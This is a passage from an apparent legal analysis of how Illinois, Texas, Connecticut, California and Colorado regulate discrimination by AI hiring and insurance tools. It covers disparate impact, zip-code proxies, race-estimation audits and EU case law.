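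The answer matters most when a tool is not given criminal records. Suppose a model rejects applicants with long gaps in their work history, and so rejects most former prisoners. The employer has not used a conviction record "as a basis" for refusing to hire them, so the conviction section may not protect them. The AI rule would protect them if former prisoners count as a protected class, because it covers effects.

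The Civil Rights Safeguard Act, which Pritzker signed on July 31, 2026, will make this question less important. It forbids employers to use "criteria or methods" with a discriminatory effect, whatever technology they use. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact And Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (2026), it expressly covers arrest and conviction records. Lawyers disagree about when it takes effect. *Looking Ahead to 2027* gives June 1, 2027, while the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) gives January 1.

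The department's chart also lists "language", but the statute protects only the right to speak one's native language at work in communications unrelated to the job. If a tool marks down a Spanish speaker for weak English, that person would have to argue, as in Colorado, that this is discrimination based on national origin or ancestry.

### Whether "employees" includes applicants

The AI rule covers recruitment and hiring, but it refers to the people it protects as "employees". LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024) records the bill's history, and the bill text on LegiScan includes the article's definition of an employee, which covers apprentices, applicants for apprenticeships, and people who do paid work for an employer in Illinois. An employer could argue that legislators meant to exclude other applicants because the definition names only those applying for apprenticeships. The pregnancy provisions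 in the same section as the AI rule support this argument because they mention job applicants and employees separately.

But "recruitment" and "hiring" would then serve almost no purpose. The rule would protect a cashier who seeks another job in the same store but not an outsider who applies for it. The definition also begins with "includes", which suggests its list of examples is incomplete.

The conviction section regulates refusals to hire but calls the rejected person an "employee" throughout. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' guide to that section, *Conviction Record Protections*, refers to the "employee or applicant". Lawyers have likewise read the AI rule as covering applicants. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Employment Practices*, for example, lists them among the people it protects. A court would probably agree. If it did not, a rejected applicant could still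 use the article's main ban, which covers any refusal to hire because of a protected class, but might find it harder to win without proof of intent.

### From considering race to causing an effect

The earlier version of House Bill 3773 covered "predictive data analytics" and protected people only from race discrimination. It would have barred employers that used such software from considering an applicant's race, or a zip code in place of race. It would also have added a similar provision on creditworthiness to the state's consumer fraud law.

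The House passed its version by 106 votes to none in April 2024. The following month, the Senate made the rule for employers much broader by extending it to AI and to every protected class in the employment article, and by adding the duty to notify employees. It also removed the consumer fraud provision, so the bill no longer covered lenders. The House accepted these changes by 100 votes to 15.

The change from "consider" to "effect" matters as much as the longer list. An employer could have complied with the earlier version by keeping race and zip codes out of its decisions. An employer that does this can still be liable under the enacted rule if its tool disadvantages Black applicants through other data, even unintentionally.

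### Two readings of "has the effect of"

The rule does not mention business necessity, the usual defense to a disparate-impact claim. Suppose a furniture warehouse in Joliet is hiring people to lift 60-pound boxes all day and uses AI to score videos of applicants lifting boxes. The tool passes 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

On the ordinary reading, the rule applies the same test as Title VII, so the warehouse could defend the tool by showing that it measures strength the job requires. Taft roughly agrees, calling the rule "potentially similar to disparate impact under Title VII". On the strict reading, the women win once they prove the tool caused the gap.

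The strict reading relies on legislators having left a condition out of the AI rule. Elsewhere in the same section, they let an employer request medical documents about pregnancy only if the request is "job-related and consistent with business necessity", so they evidently knew how to write such a condition. The exemption for professionally developed ability tests also supports this reading, because it protects a test only if the test "does not have the effect of unlawful discrimination", with no exception for useful tests that have that effect. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, from an association of human resources professionals, describes the AI rule as a "blanket ban" on tools that subject people to discrimination, but that description leaves open what counts as discrimination.

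Supporters of the ordinary reading can reply that the phrase had a settled meaning before anyone applied it to AI. The federal Title VI regulations that the Justice Department cut back in December 2025 used almost the same words, and courts applying them let defendants justify a practice with unequal effects. Illinois used similar wording in a 2003 civil rights law for state and local government. The Illinois Supreme Court has also looked to Title VII cases when interpreting the Human Rights Act, as in *Zaderaka v. Illinois Human Rights Commission* (1989).

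The strict reading would also produce odd results. The warehouse would break the AI rule by letting software score the videos, but a supervisor who scored them by the same standard could rely on business necessity. With eighteen classes to compare, nearly every useful tool would produce a gap for at least one. Employers might respond by adjusting scores based on race or sex, which Title VII forbids.

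Both sides can cite the Civil Rights Safeguard Act. It describes disparate impact in nearly the same words as the AI rule but gives employers a defense if their criteria are job-related and necessary. Legislators may have been spelling out a defense they thought those words already implied, or adding one they thought the words did not imply. If the AI rule keeps its present wording when the new act starts, both will cover the warehouse's tool. On the strict reading, the warehouse could prove necessity under the new act and still lose under the AI rule over the same 40-point gap. Courts usually try to avoid such conflicts, so the ordinary reading seems more likely to prevail.

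Employers would still have some defenses under the strict reading. The act protects a disability only if it is "unrelated to the person's ability" to do the job, so an employer can win by showing that the disability prevents someone from doing the work. The act also exempts selection for "bona fide occupational qualifications", which the warehouse could try to invoke for lifting strength. Courts have usually limited that defense to the rare jobs that require a particular sex, religion or age.

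### The withdrawn rules

The AI rule requires the Illinois Department of Human Rights to adopt any rules necessary to implement and enforce it. The department could therefore have tried to clarify what counts as discrimination and whether necessity is a defense. But its draft, *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), published on May 15, dealt only with notices and records.

The draft would have required employers to give notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, even if the tool had no discriminatory effect. It expressly included "prospective employees", who would have received the notice in the job posting. Current employees would have received one every year and within 30 days after the employer introduced a new or substantially updated system. The notice would have named the system, its developer, the decisions and jobs it affected, and the kinds of personal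 data it used. It would have given a contact and explained how to request an accommodation. Employers would not have had to disclose how often the tool selected members of each class.

The draft would also have treated some outside companies as employers if they exercised control over an employer's decisions. A recruiting firm that screened applicants for a hospital might therefore have had to give notice too, although the AI rule mentions only employers.

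On June 2, the department withdrew the proposal and postponed the public hearing set for June 10. It said it needed to continue "collaboration with other state agencies", according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026). Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the department gave no new timetable. The department had apparently not published a new draft by early December. The statute remains in force, so employers must already give notice, but no rule specifies when or how.

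### Who can complain

Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, the Illinois rule lets the people it protects enforce it themselves. The woman with the order of protection could file a charge with the Department of Human Rights. She would have two years to file, up from 300 days before 2025, according to the law firm Heyl Royster. The department investigates, and if it finds substantial evidence, the case can go to the Illinois Human Rights Commission, a separate body that decides discrimination cases, or to a state court. She can also go to court if the department dismisses her charge or takes more than a year to decide. If she wins, she can recover lost pay, other damages and her lawyer's fees.

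An employee must file a charge before suing, and she must already have suffered an injury. Illinois housing law also lets people complain about a violation that is about to occur. An employee who learns that her company will soon use a questionable promotion tool has to wait until it harms her. The department can also start a case without a complaint.

Failing to give notice is a separate civil rights violation, so an employee could bring a charge over it even if the tool treated everyone fairly. She might struggle to show how the missing notice harmed her. For most applicants, the notice is more useful as a warning that software may have contributed to their rejection.

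Proving the effect is harder because Illinois employers do not have to test their tools or publish selection rates. An applicant usually knows only her own result, so she would need the employer's records on other applicants. The department's current regulations require employers to keep applications for one year, but applicants have two years to file a charge. An applicant who files in the second year may therefore find that the employer has lawfully deleted the data she needs. The withdrawn draft would have required employers to keep applications and records of their AI use for three years.

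## Zip codes and other stand-ins for protected classes

The Illinois AI rule also forbids employers to use zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". A proxy is a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected class. Zip codes can do this because many American neighborhoods remain segregated, so an address is often a good indicator of a person's race. Illinois was one of the first states to ban the practice expressly, according to *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers’ Use of AI* (Pearlman, Slowik and Young, 2024).

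### How a model can sort people by race without seeing it

Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to choose applicants for interviews. The records don't include race, but they show that managers hired few people from area A, so the model gives applicants from that area lower scores. A thousand people then apply.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Share selected | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected |
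|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 400 | 100 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Area B | 50 | 450 | 40% | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 30% | 100 | 200 |

The model selects 22.2 percent of the Black applicants and 36.4 percent of the white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.61. Yet within each area it selects both groups at the same rate. The gap arises because 89 percent of the Black applicants live in area A, while 82 percent of the white applicants live in area B, where the selection rate is higher.

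If the company deletes the area from its data and retrains the model, the new model can use each applicant's high school instead, if the records include it. Suppose each area has one school, and nine in ten applicants from each area, whatever their race, attended the local one. If the new model selects 20 percent of applicants from area A's school and 40 percent from area B's, it picks 107 Black and 193 white applicants, and the impact ratio rises only to 0.68.

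A model with more variables, such as previous employers and telephone numbers, could reconstruct the area almost exactly. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Its engineers made the tool neutral to that word and a few others but could not be sure it would not start marking down résumés for other words, and the company abandoned the project.

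Deleting a variable works when no other variable carries the same information. If applicants' schools had been unrelated to where they lived, the model in the example would have had no information about race left and would have selected both groups at about the same rate.

### What scholars count as proxy discrimination

A variable can correlate with race and still be reasonable to consider, so legal scholars have tried to define when its use is wrong. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use a narrow definition, under which a practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the company at least partly because it correlates with a protected class. If the managers in the example avoided area A because they disliked hiring Black workers, the area is useful to the model because it predicts that dislike. If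 people from area A are often late because the bus service is poor, and this is equally true of Black and white residents, the area is not a proxy in their sense, though using it could still produce a disparate impact.

Prince and Schwarcz expect AI to discriminate by proxy, even when nobody intends it, whenever a protected class helps predict the result and the model cannot use the class directly. One remedy they discuss is to include the class during training so that other variables do not stand in for it. The model then scores people with everyone assigned the same value for that class.

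Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst were more doubtful about existing law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). The same variables often help predict both a person's protected class and their ability to do the job, so removing them makes the model less accurate. A company can then defend the model as a business necessity because it predicts well.

Other scholars think rules about inputs are largely a mistake. Talia Gillis argued in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), a study of lending, that regulators should test a model's results instead of inspecting its list of variables. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues go further in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), arguing that a model may sometimes treat a disadvantaged group better if race is one of its inputs. For example, an employment gap may be a poor measure of applicants who have trouble finding work because of discrimination,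 and a model without data on race will penalize them for it as much as anyone else. An employer in the United States that used race this way would risk a disparate-treatment claim.

Illinois has adopted both approaches. Its ban on discriminatory effects concerns results, while the zip code clause names one particular input.

### The Illinois clause

The Illinois General Assembly joined the zip code clause to the ban on discriminatory effects with the word "or", so a worker should be able to bring a claim under the zip code clause without proving a discriminatory effect.

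Read literally, the clause applies even when no AI is used. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only in the first half of the sentence, so a manager who sorts paper applications by zip code could violate the second half. An employer could reply that the subsection is titled "Use of artificial intelligence" and that its notice requirement also covers only AI. Courts use headings to resolve ambiguity, but seldom to add a condition to clear text.

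The clause covers every protected class in the employment article, so it would apply if an employer avoided a zip code because many retired people lived there. But the act does not define "proxy", and the rules that the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed and withdrew in 2026 did not mention zip codes or proxies. Employers therefore have to rely on the act's text, which can be read in at least three ways.

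Under an intent reading, an employer violates the clause only by choosing zip codes in order to sort people by a protected class. This fits ordinary English, since someone who uses a shoe as a hammer does so on purpose. It also fits the contrast with "has the effect of" in the first half of the sentence. An employer that kept a model after learning that zip codes cause a racial gap would not necessarily violate the clause. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the US Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of an effect, not merely in spite of it.

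The intent reading adds little to existing law, because Illinois already prohibited intentional discrimination by race, whether an employer used zip codes or anything else. It also suits software poorly, because a model may rely on zip codes that improved its predictions during training, even though nobody at the employer or the developer chose them to discriminate by race.

Statisticians call a variable a proxy if it carries information about another variable, regardless of anyone's intent. If the clause uses the word this way, an employer violates it when zip codes correlate with a protected class and their use puts that class at a disadvantage. This reading has some support, because Illinois courts interpret the Human Rights Act generously in light of its remedial purpose. But when an employer uses AI, it makes the clause overlap almost completely with the ban on discriminatory effects.

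Some advice to employers suggests that Illinois law bars them from using zip codes in AI models at all. The National Law Review's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2026) states that the law "prohibits proxy discrimination inputs such as zipcodes". McDonald Hopkins' *Illinois now requires employers to disclose the use of AI* describes a ban on discrimination "on the basis of protected class or zip code", as if zip code were itself a protected class.

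Reading the provision as a complete ban on zip codes would make the words "as a proxy for protected classes" redundant. The bill's history also counts against this reading. The Senate removed a credit provision, which appears in the earlier version on LegiScan, that would have stopped lenders from rejecting people based on information that tied risk to their "race or zip code". That provision did not mention proxies, so legislators had an example of an unconditional rule and did not use it for employers. A complete ban would, however, be the easiest to enforce, because an investigator would need only the model's list of variables. It would also require employers to remove the address line from a résumé before software read it.

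### A commuting-distance filter

The three readings lead to different results for an employer that screens applicants by distance. Suppose a Chicago bakery starts work at 4 a.m. and uses software to reject anyone whose zip code lies more than 10 miles away. Employers have a plausible reason for such filters. Don Peck reported in *The Atlantic* in 2013 that Evolv, a company that analyzed hiring data, had found a link between commuting distance and how long people stayed in a job. But Evolv left distance out of applicants' scores because neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup.

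| The bakery's filter | Intent | Correlation and effect | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner chose 10 miles to exclude a Black neighborhood, and it does | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| The owner chose 10 miles to prevent lateness, but the filter mostly excludes Black applicants | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| The owner chose 10 miles to prevent lateness, and no protected class does worse | No violation | No violation | Violation |

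The second row is the hardest case and probably the most common one. Under the definition that Prince and Schwarcz use, the bakery is using zip codes as a proxy for distance if distance predicts lateness equally well among Black and white workers, but as a proxy for race if distance predicts only the ratings of a supervisor who is harsher on Black workers. A court could adopt this distinction as a fourth reading, since the clause only forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. But the worker would need statistical evidence that few applicants could obtain.

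A complete ban is the least likely of the three main readings, and the choice between the other two is close. The wording supports the intent reading, but the effect reading better fits a rule about software, which has no purposes of its own.

### What the clause adds, and how far it reaches

Under the effect reading, the clause adds little if the employer uses AI, because the ban on discriminatory effects already covers the bakery. The clause could still matter if a court read a business-necessity defense into that ban but not into the clause.

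The clause may have more effect on employers that don't use AI, but perhaps only until the Civil Rights Safeguard Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0744*) bans discriminatory effects regardless of the technology an employer uses. Kilpatrick's *Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act* (2026) supports the earlier of the two suggested starting dates, January 1, 2027. Once the act is in force, the bakery could defend its distance rule as necessary, but a rejected applicant could still win by pointing to a fairer method that would work as well, such as asking everyone whether they can reliably arrive by 4 a.m.

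The same act keeps an older Illinois rule that bars lenders from refusing a loan because the property is in a particular area, but only when the refusal is based on unlawful discrimination. The rule therefore restricts the use of location without banning it altogether.

The clause names only zip codes, and a court would probably not extend it to street addresses, map coordinates, school districts or census tracts. Census tracts, the small areas the Census Bureau uses for its statistics, can be a better guide to race than zip codes because they typically have about 4,000 residents, fewer than most urban zip codes. The earlier bill covered "biographical information, such as race or zip code", which would easily have included an address, but the enacted clause has no "such as".

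This gap matters most if the clause is a complete ban. The bakery could calculate the same 10-mile limit from street addresses, reject the same people and comply with the clause. Workers would still have some protection, because an AI tool that used tracts would violate the main ban if it had a discriminatory effect.

The clause may also cover some attempts to help the groups it protects. Suppose a hospital wants more Black applicants and uses AI to send job advertisements to mostly Black zip codes, deliberately using zip codes as a proxy for race. The earlier bill applied only when an employer used the proxy "to reject an applicant", and it expressly allowed software that supported "an inclusive and diverse workforce". Legislators removed both limits. The hospital could argue that an extra advertisement discriminates against nobody, but that argument is much weaker on the intent reading,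 under which the hospital's purpose is the violation.

### California's general definition

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment apply to employers with at least five employees and define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", according to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026). The definition does not name any variable. The Act is the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main law on job discrimination. The regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

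The California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) gives the draft definition of a proxy as "a technically neutral characteristic or category correlated with" a protected class. The council, which writes the department's regulations, later removed "technically neutral" and added "closely" before "correlated". The first change includes characteristics that hardly look neutral, such as membership in a women's engineering society. The second excludes weak correlations, which appear between almost any two things in a large enough data set.

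For its draft, the council relied on *Johnson Controls v. FEHC* (1990), a California case about a company that barred women from battery factory jobs involving lead unless they could show they were unable to have children. The court noted that a seemingly neutral trait may be only a proxy for membership in a protected class. The ability to bear children is an extreme example of such a proxy, since no man has it.

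Most proxies are less exact, and the regulations don't specify how close a correlation must be. In the hiring example, someone who guessed that every applicant from area A was Black and every applicant from area B was white would be correct for 850 of the 1,000 applicants. Someone who guessed from the school would be correct for 780. Both proxies might count as "closely correlated", or only the first might.

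Whether a criterion is a close proxy would seldom decide a case, because California does not ban proxies as such. The main rule, quoted in Ogletree Deakins (2025), lists proxies among the selection criteria that an employer may not use if they discriminate on a protected basis. An employer may therefore use a close proxy that does not discriminate, but may not use a criterion that discriminates, even if it is not a close proxy. California's approach is closest to reading the Illinois clause as a ban on using zip codes with a discriminatory effect, but it also covers schools, census tracts and addresses.

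The California Civil Rights Council explained that an employer could justify a criterion as job-related and necessary if no equally effective alternative was less discriminatory. Evidence that the employer tested its system for bias is also relevant in California, including how recent and thorough the tests were. The Illinois rule does not mention such evidence. California employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, which gives applicants a better chance of finding out whether a proxy affected the result.

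### CHEZ and the electricity meters

The EU's leading case on location and ethnicity concerned electricity meters. The electricity company CHEZ hung them six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In other districts it hung them at about 1.7 meters, low enough for people to read. CHEZ said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she could not check her bills.

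In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district but at an accessible height elsewhere. The EU Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people in the district, even though it treated every household there alike and some of them were not Roma.

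The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence that pointed to such reasons. The company had said that Roma caused most of the tampering, and it had not produced evidence of the damage. It had also applied the measure to everyone in the district for years, including people who had never tampered with their meters. Even if this did not prove direct discrimination, the practice would be indirect discrimination unless the company could show it was necessary and proportionate. The Court doubted that it could, because the high meters were offensive and stigmatizing and kept people from monitoring their electricity use.

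EU law allows a company to justify indirect ethnic discrimination but, with narrow exceptions, not direct discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers too readily treat biased software as indirect discrimination. They say some algorithms discriminate directly, for instance when a proxy is inseparable from a protected ground, even if the developer did not intend to discriminate.

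The Court has not accepted every geographical proxy. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification because he was born outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The lender's category covered people of many ethnic origins, unlike a district that a company associates with Roma.

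In the EU, the 80 white applicants from area A whom the model rejected in the hiring example could rely on *CHEZ* to argue that they suffered the same disadvantage as their Black neighbors. In Illinois, their position is clear only if the zip code clause is a complete ban, because using the zip code would then be the violation. Under the other readings of the clause, they would have to persuade a court that the law protects people whom an employer disadvantages because of their neighbors' race.

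### Inferring race in order to test for bias

An employer can find a proxy by comparing results between groups, but only if it knows who belongs to each group. If applicants have not stated their race, an auditor may estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 to study differences in health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to look for discrimination in car loans.

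The method combines an applicant's surname and address to estimate her race. For simplicity, suppose an auditor uses it in a country with 40 million Black residents, 200 million white residents and no other groups.

1. Look up the surname in a census list. Here, 40 percent of the people who have it are Black and 60 percent are white.
2. Find the applicant's census tract and calculate what share of each group lives there. The tract has 3,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, or 0.0075 percent of the country's Black population and 0.0005 percent of its white population.
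3. Multiply the two figures for each group. The results are 0.0030 for Black (0.40 × 0.0075) and 0.0003 for white (0.60 × 0.0005).
4. Divide each result by their sum. The applicant has a 91 percent chance of being Black (0.0030 ÷ 0.0033) and a 9 percent chance of being white.

The estimated chance of being Black is only 15 percent for someone with the same surname who lives in a tract with 200 Black and 3,800 white residents. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

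Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the result often depends on the address. Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber tested the method on voter records in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2024). They found that members of minorities who live in wealthy, highly educated areas are the most likely to be misclassified as white.

Such errors can distort an audit in either direction. Suppose surnames in the hiring example give no useful information. An auditor who assigns everyone their most likely race will count all of area A as Black and all of area B as white. The impact ratio will then be 0.50 instead of the true 0.61. A better method is to count each person from area A as 80 percent Black and each person from area B as 10 percent Black, which gives the true ratio.

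But that method works here only because the model treats Black and white applicants from the same area alike. Suppose the model instead selects 72 Black and 28 white applicants from area A, and 10 Black and 190 white applicants from area B. The true ratio falls to 0.46, but the estimate stays at 0.61 because the total selected from each area has not changed. The audit misses all the discrimination within areas.

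Cory McCartan, Robin Fisher and colleagues describe this general problem in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024) and propose a statistical correction. They tested it on North Carolina voter records, which include voters' stated race, and it reduced error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The correction depends on another assumption, that surname has no effect on the result after accounting for race, location and other known characteristics. A hiring tool that reads applicants' names could violate that assumption.

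### Could the Illinois clause forbid the test?

An auditor who uses this method treats location as a proxy for race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the word in the title of its 2014 paper on the method, *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity*. Auditors generally prefer small census areas but may use the zip code when an address is incomplete. An Illinois employer that used zip codes this way would fall within the literal wording of the clause.

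The intent reading is usually the narrowest, but it creates the greatest risk for this audit because the auditor chooses the zip code to indicate race. J. J. Keller, a compliance company, tells employers that they may not use zip codes "as a proxy to determine protected trait", which describes this kind of audit better than most hiring tools. Under the effect reading, the audit is lawful because it disadvantages nobody. Under the complete-ban reading, it is probably lawful if the zip codes stay out of the hiring model.

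An employer has a good defense even under the intent reading. The clause begins "With respect to recruitment, hiring, promotion" and other employment decisions, and testing last year's results is not such a decision. A worker would also struggle to show an injury. That defense is weaker if the employer uses the estimates to change who gets hired.

Employers have more reason to test for discrimination now that Illinois is extending liability for unintended effects. The law firm Littler recommends that they audit their practices through a lawyer, so that the results may stay confidential. Employers can reduce the risk from the zip code clause by inviting applicants to disclose their race, or by estimating race from census tracts and keeping the estimates from the people who make hiring decisions. Colorado's 2024 act exempted the use of a system solely to test it for discrimination. The Illinois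 AI rule has no such exemption, although the legislature could add one in a single sentence.

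## How Texas, Connecticut and Colorado's insurance law name the groups

The Illinois zip code clause leaves open whether an employer must intend to discriminate. Texas's AI law covers many groups but explicitly bans only intentional discrimination. Connecticut added its AI provisions to an existing statute in 2026, as Illinois had done. Colorado's list of protected groups for insurers is older than the state's repealed AI act and is still law.

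### Texas: many groups, but only intentional discrimination

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a protected class as a group of people with a "characteristic, quality, belief, or status" that state or federal civil rights laws protect from discrimination. The definition lists race, color, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability, but it introduces them with the word "includes", so other characteristics can also qualify. For instance, someone with an inherited risk of cancer belongs to a protected class because federal employment law protects genetic information.

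Texas's definition is slightly narrower than Colorado's 2024 catch-all clause, which covered classes protected under any state or federal law, because in Texas the law protecting the class must be a civil rights law. Citizenship status might not qualify, since the federal ban on citizenship discrimination is part of immigration law. Protection under a city ordinance doesn't count. Another section of the act overrides any local rule on the use of AI, so Austin could not require a bias audit like New York City's.

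The Texas act bans building or using an AI system if the aim is to "unlawfully discriminate" against people in a protected class and doing so would break a state or federal law. The attorney general must therefore prove both intent and a breach of some other law. This wording avoids the dispute over "unlawful" in Colorado's 2024 act. The Texas definition includes age with no minimum, but the act still does not help a 25-year-old whom a hiring model rejects as too young, because the employer has broken no other law.

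A law can define protected classes broadly and still impose narrow liability, because liability also depends on what conduct the law bans. Texas legislators could include almost every recognized class with little added burden on business, because the act penalizes only conduct that was already illegal.

Earlier versions of the Texas act would have gone further. The Texas Legislature's draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* used Colorado's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and covered "actual or perceived" traits. House Bill 1709 referred instead to unlawful discrimination against a "protected classification" under state or federal law. On March 14, 2025, its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, proposed the bill that became the present act. That bill added the requirement of intent, according to Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two-Step*.

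### A disparate impact that nobody intended

A hypothetical home-care agency in Houston asks applicants to answer questions on video. An AI tool transcribes the answers and scores the text. It makes more mistakes with foreign accents, but nobody at the agency or the developer knows this. The agency interviews 120 of 200 applicants born in the United States and 60 of 200 born abroad. These selection rates of 60 and 30 percent give an impact ratio of 0.50.

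The rejected applicants born abroad belong to a protected class, because the Texas act names national origin. The attorney general would still lose a case under the act, because it provides that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate", and there is no other evidence of intent.

The Texas act does not prevent the same applicants from bringing a disparate-impact claim under Title VII if the agency has at least fifteen employees. The agency would then have to show that the scores are job-related, which would be difficult if they partly reflect transcription errors.

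The result under the Texas act could change if the agency's director learned about the gap. Keeping the tool because it is cheap would probably not prove intent, since courts usually distinguish between wanting an effect and tolerating it. But if the director replied to a warning by writing that clients prefer American-born aides, the message and the gap together could prove intent. The words "by itself" allow the attorney general to use the gap as supporting evidence.

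Even then, the attorney general must give the agency 60 days' notice and cannot sue if, in that time, the agency fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies. An uncured violation carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if a court considers it curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. A company also avoids liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing. Read literally, this defense would protect the agency even if it found the gap and deliberately kept the tool, though a court might hesitate to go that far. The defense gives companies a reason to test their tools, which the act does not require.

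The applicants cannot sue under the act, and they may not be able to use the complaint website it requires, because the website is for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context. The attorney general can use the act's special power to demand information about an AI system only after someone complains through that website.

The act also exempts insurers that are subject to the state's insurance laws on unfair practices, and it treats a federally insured bank as compliant if it obeys all banking laws. An exempt insurer can therefore deliberately discriminate against a Texan in a protected class without violating the AI act, although insurance law may still forbid it.

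### Connecticut: two sentences in an old statute

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) does not list protected classes for AI. It relies on the state's existing employment discrimination law, to which it added two sentences that took effect on October 1, 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act, Public Act 26-15, on May 27, 2026, according to *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

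Legislators placed the sentences in the main ban on discrimination by employers. That ban already named seventeen characteristics:

- race, color, religious creed, national origin and ancestry
- age, sex, gender identity or expression, and marital status
- mental, intellectual, learning and physical disability
- status as a veteran
- status as a victim of domestic violence, sexual assault or human trafficking

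Under the first new sentence, the use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. If a tool rejects a veteran because of his military service, the employer cannot escape liability by showing that software made the choice. This probably changes little, because Connecticut law never recognized such a defense. Unlike the Illinois AI rule, the sentence does not create a new kind of violation. It also does not mention unintended effects, so a worker claiming disparate impact must rely on the older statute and the cases that interpret it.

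The second sentence allows the state's human rights commission or a court to consider evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts". They may look at the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response, much as in California.

Such evidence can help either side. If a hospital in New Haven finds that its tool selects women at 70 percent of the rate for men, retrains it and tests it again, the records are evidence that the hospital tried to avoid discrimination. If it ignores the result, a rejected woman can use the same records against it. The act does not specify how much weight testing deserves. Good testing is probably better evidence against a claim of intentional discrimination than against a claim of disparate impact, because an employer can test carefully and still use a tool with an unjustified effect.

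Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* notes that Connecticut's act, unlike New York City's law, does not require employers to test their tools. The act's separate notice duties, which apply only to tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027, require employers to tell applicants which tool they use and what personal data it analyzes. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but workers can bring discrimination complaints themselves.

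### Classes outside the two sentences

Connecticut's protected classes are spread across several provisions. In 1991 legislators protected sexual orientation in a separate law instead of adding it to the main list, as the Connecticut Employment Law Blog's *Employment Law Checklist Project* (2019) explains. The 2026 act therefore repeats its two new sentences, with small changes, in the section on sexual orientation and civil union status.

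The 2026 act does not repeat the new sentences in the provisions on genetic information and pregnancy, or in the bans that apply to employment agencies and labor unions. The omission matters little for pregnancy, because Connecticut's definition of sex discrimination includes it, but no other protected category includes genetic information. Connecticut also protects people with erased criminal records in a separate section, which the act did not amend.

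An employer whose tool used genetic information could argue that legislators wrote the sentence on defenses twice and deliberately left it out of the genetic provision. The worker could answer that using software was not a defense before 2026, and that a clarification for one group does not create a defense against another. The worker has the better argument, but it would have been unnecessary if the act had applied the sentence to every discriminatory practice in the chapter.

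An older rule in the same statute bars employers from asking for an applicant's age, date of birth or graduation dates on an initial application, unless the job or another law requires it. Screening tools therefore receive less direct information about age, though applicants may still put dates on their résumés. The rule also leaves employers with less data for testing whether a tool disadvantages older applicants.

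### Colorado's closed list for insurers

The Colorado General Assembly's Senate Bill 21-169, *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (2021), forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly because of "race, color, national or ethnic origin," religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The list has no catch-all clause. Governor Polis signed the bill in July 2021, nearly three years before the state's AI act.

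The law applies the list to insurers' algorithms and to the outside data they use, such as credit scores, shopping habits, location, education and court records. Many of these variables can act as proxies. An insurer discriminates unfairly if three conditions are met:

1. The data or model correlates with a listed class.
2. Its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for that class.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

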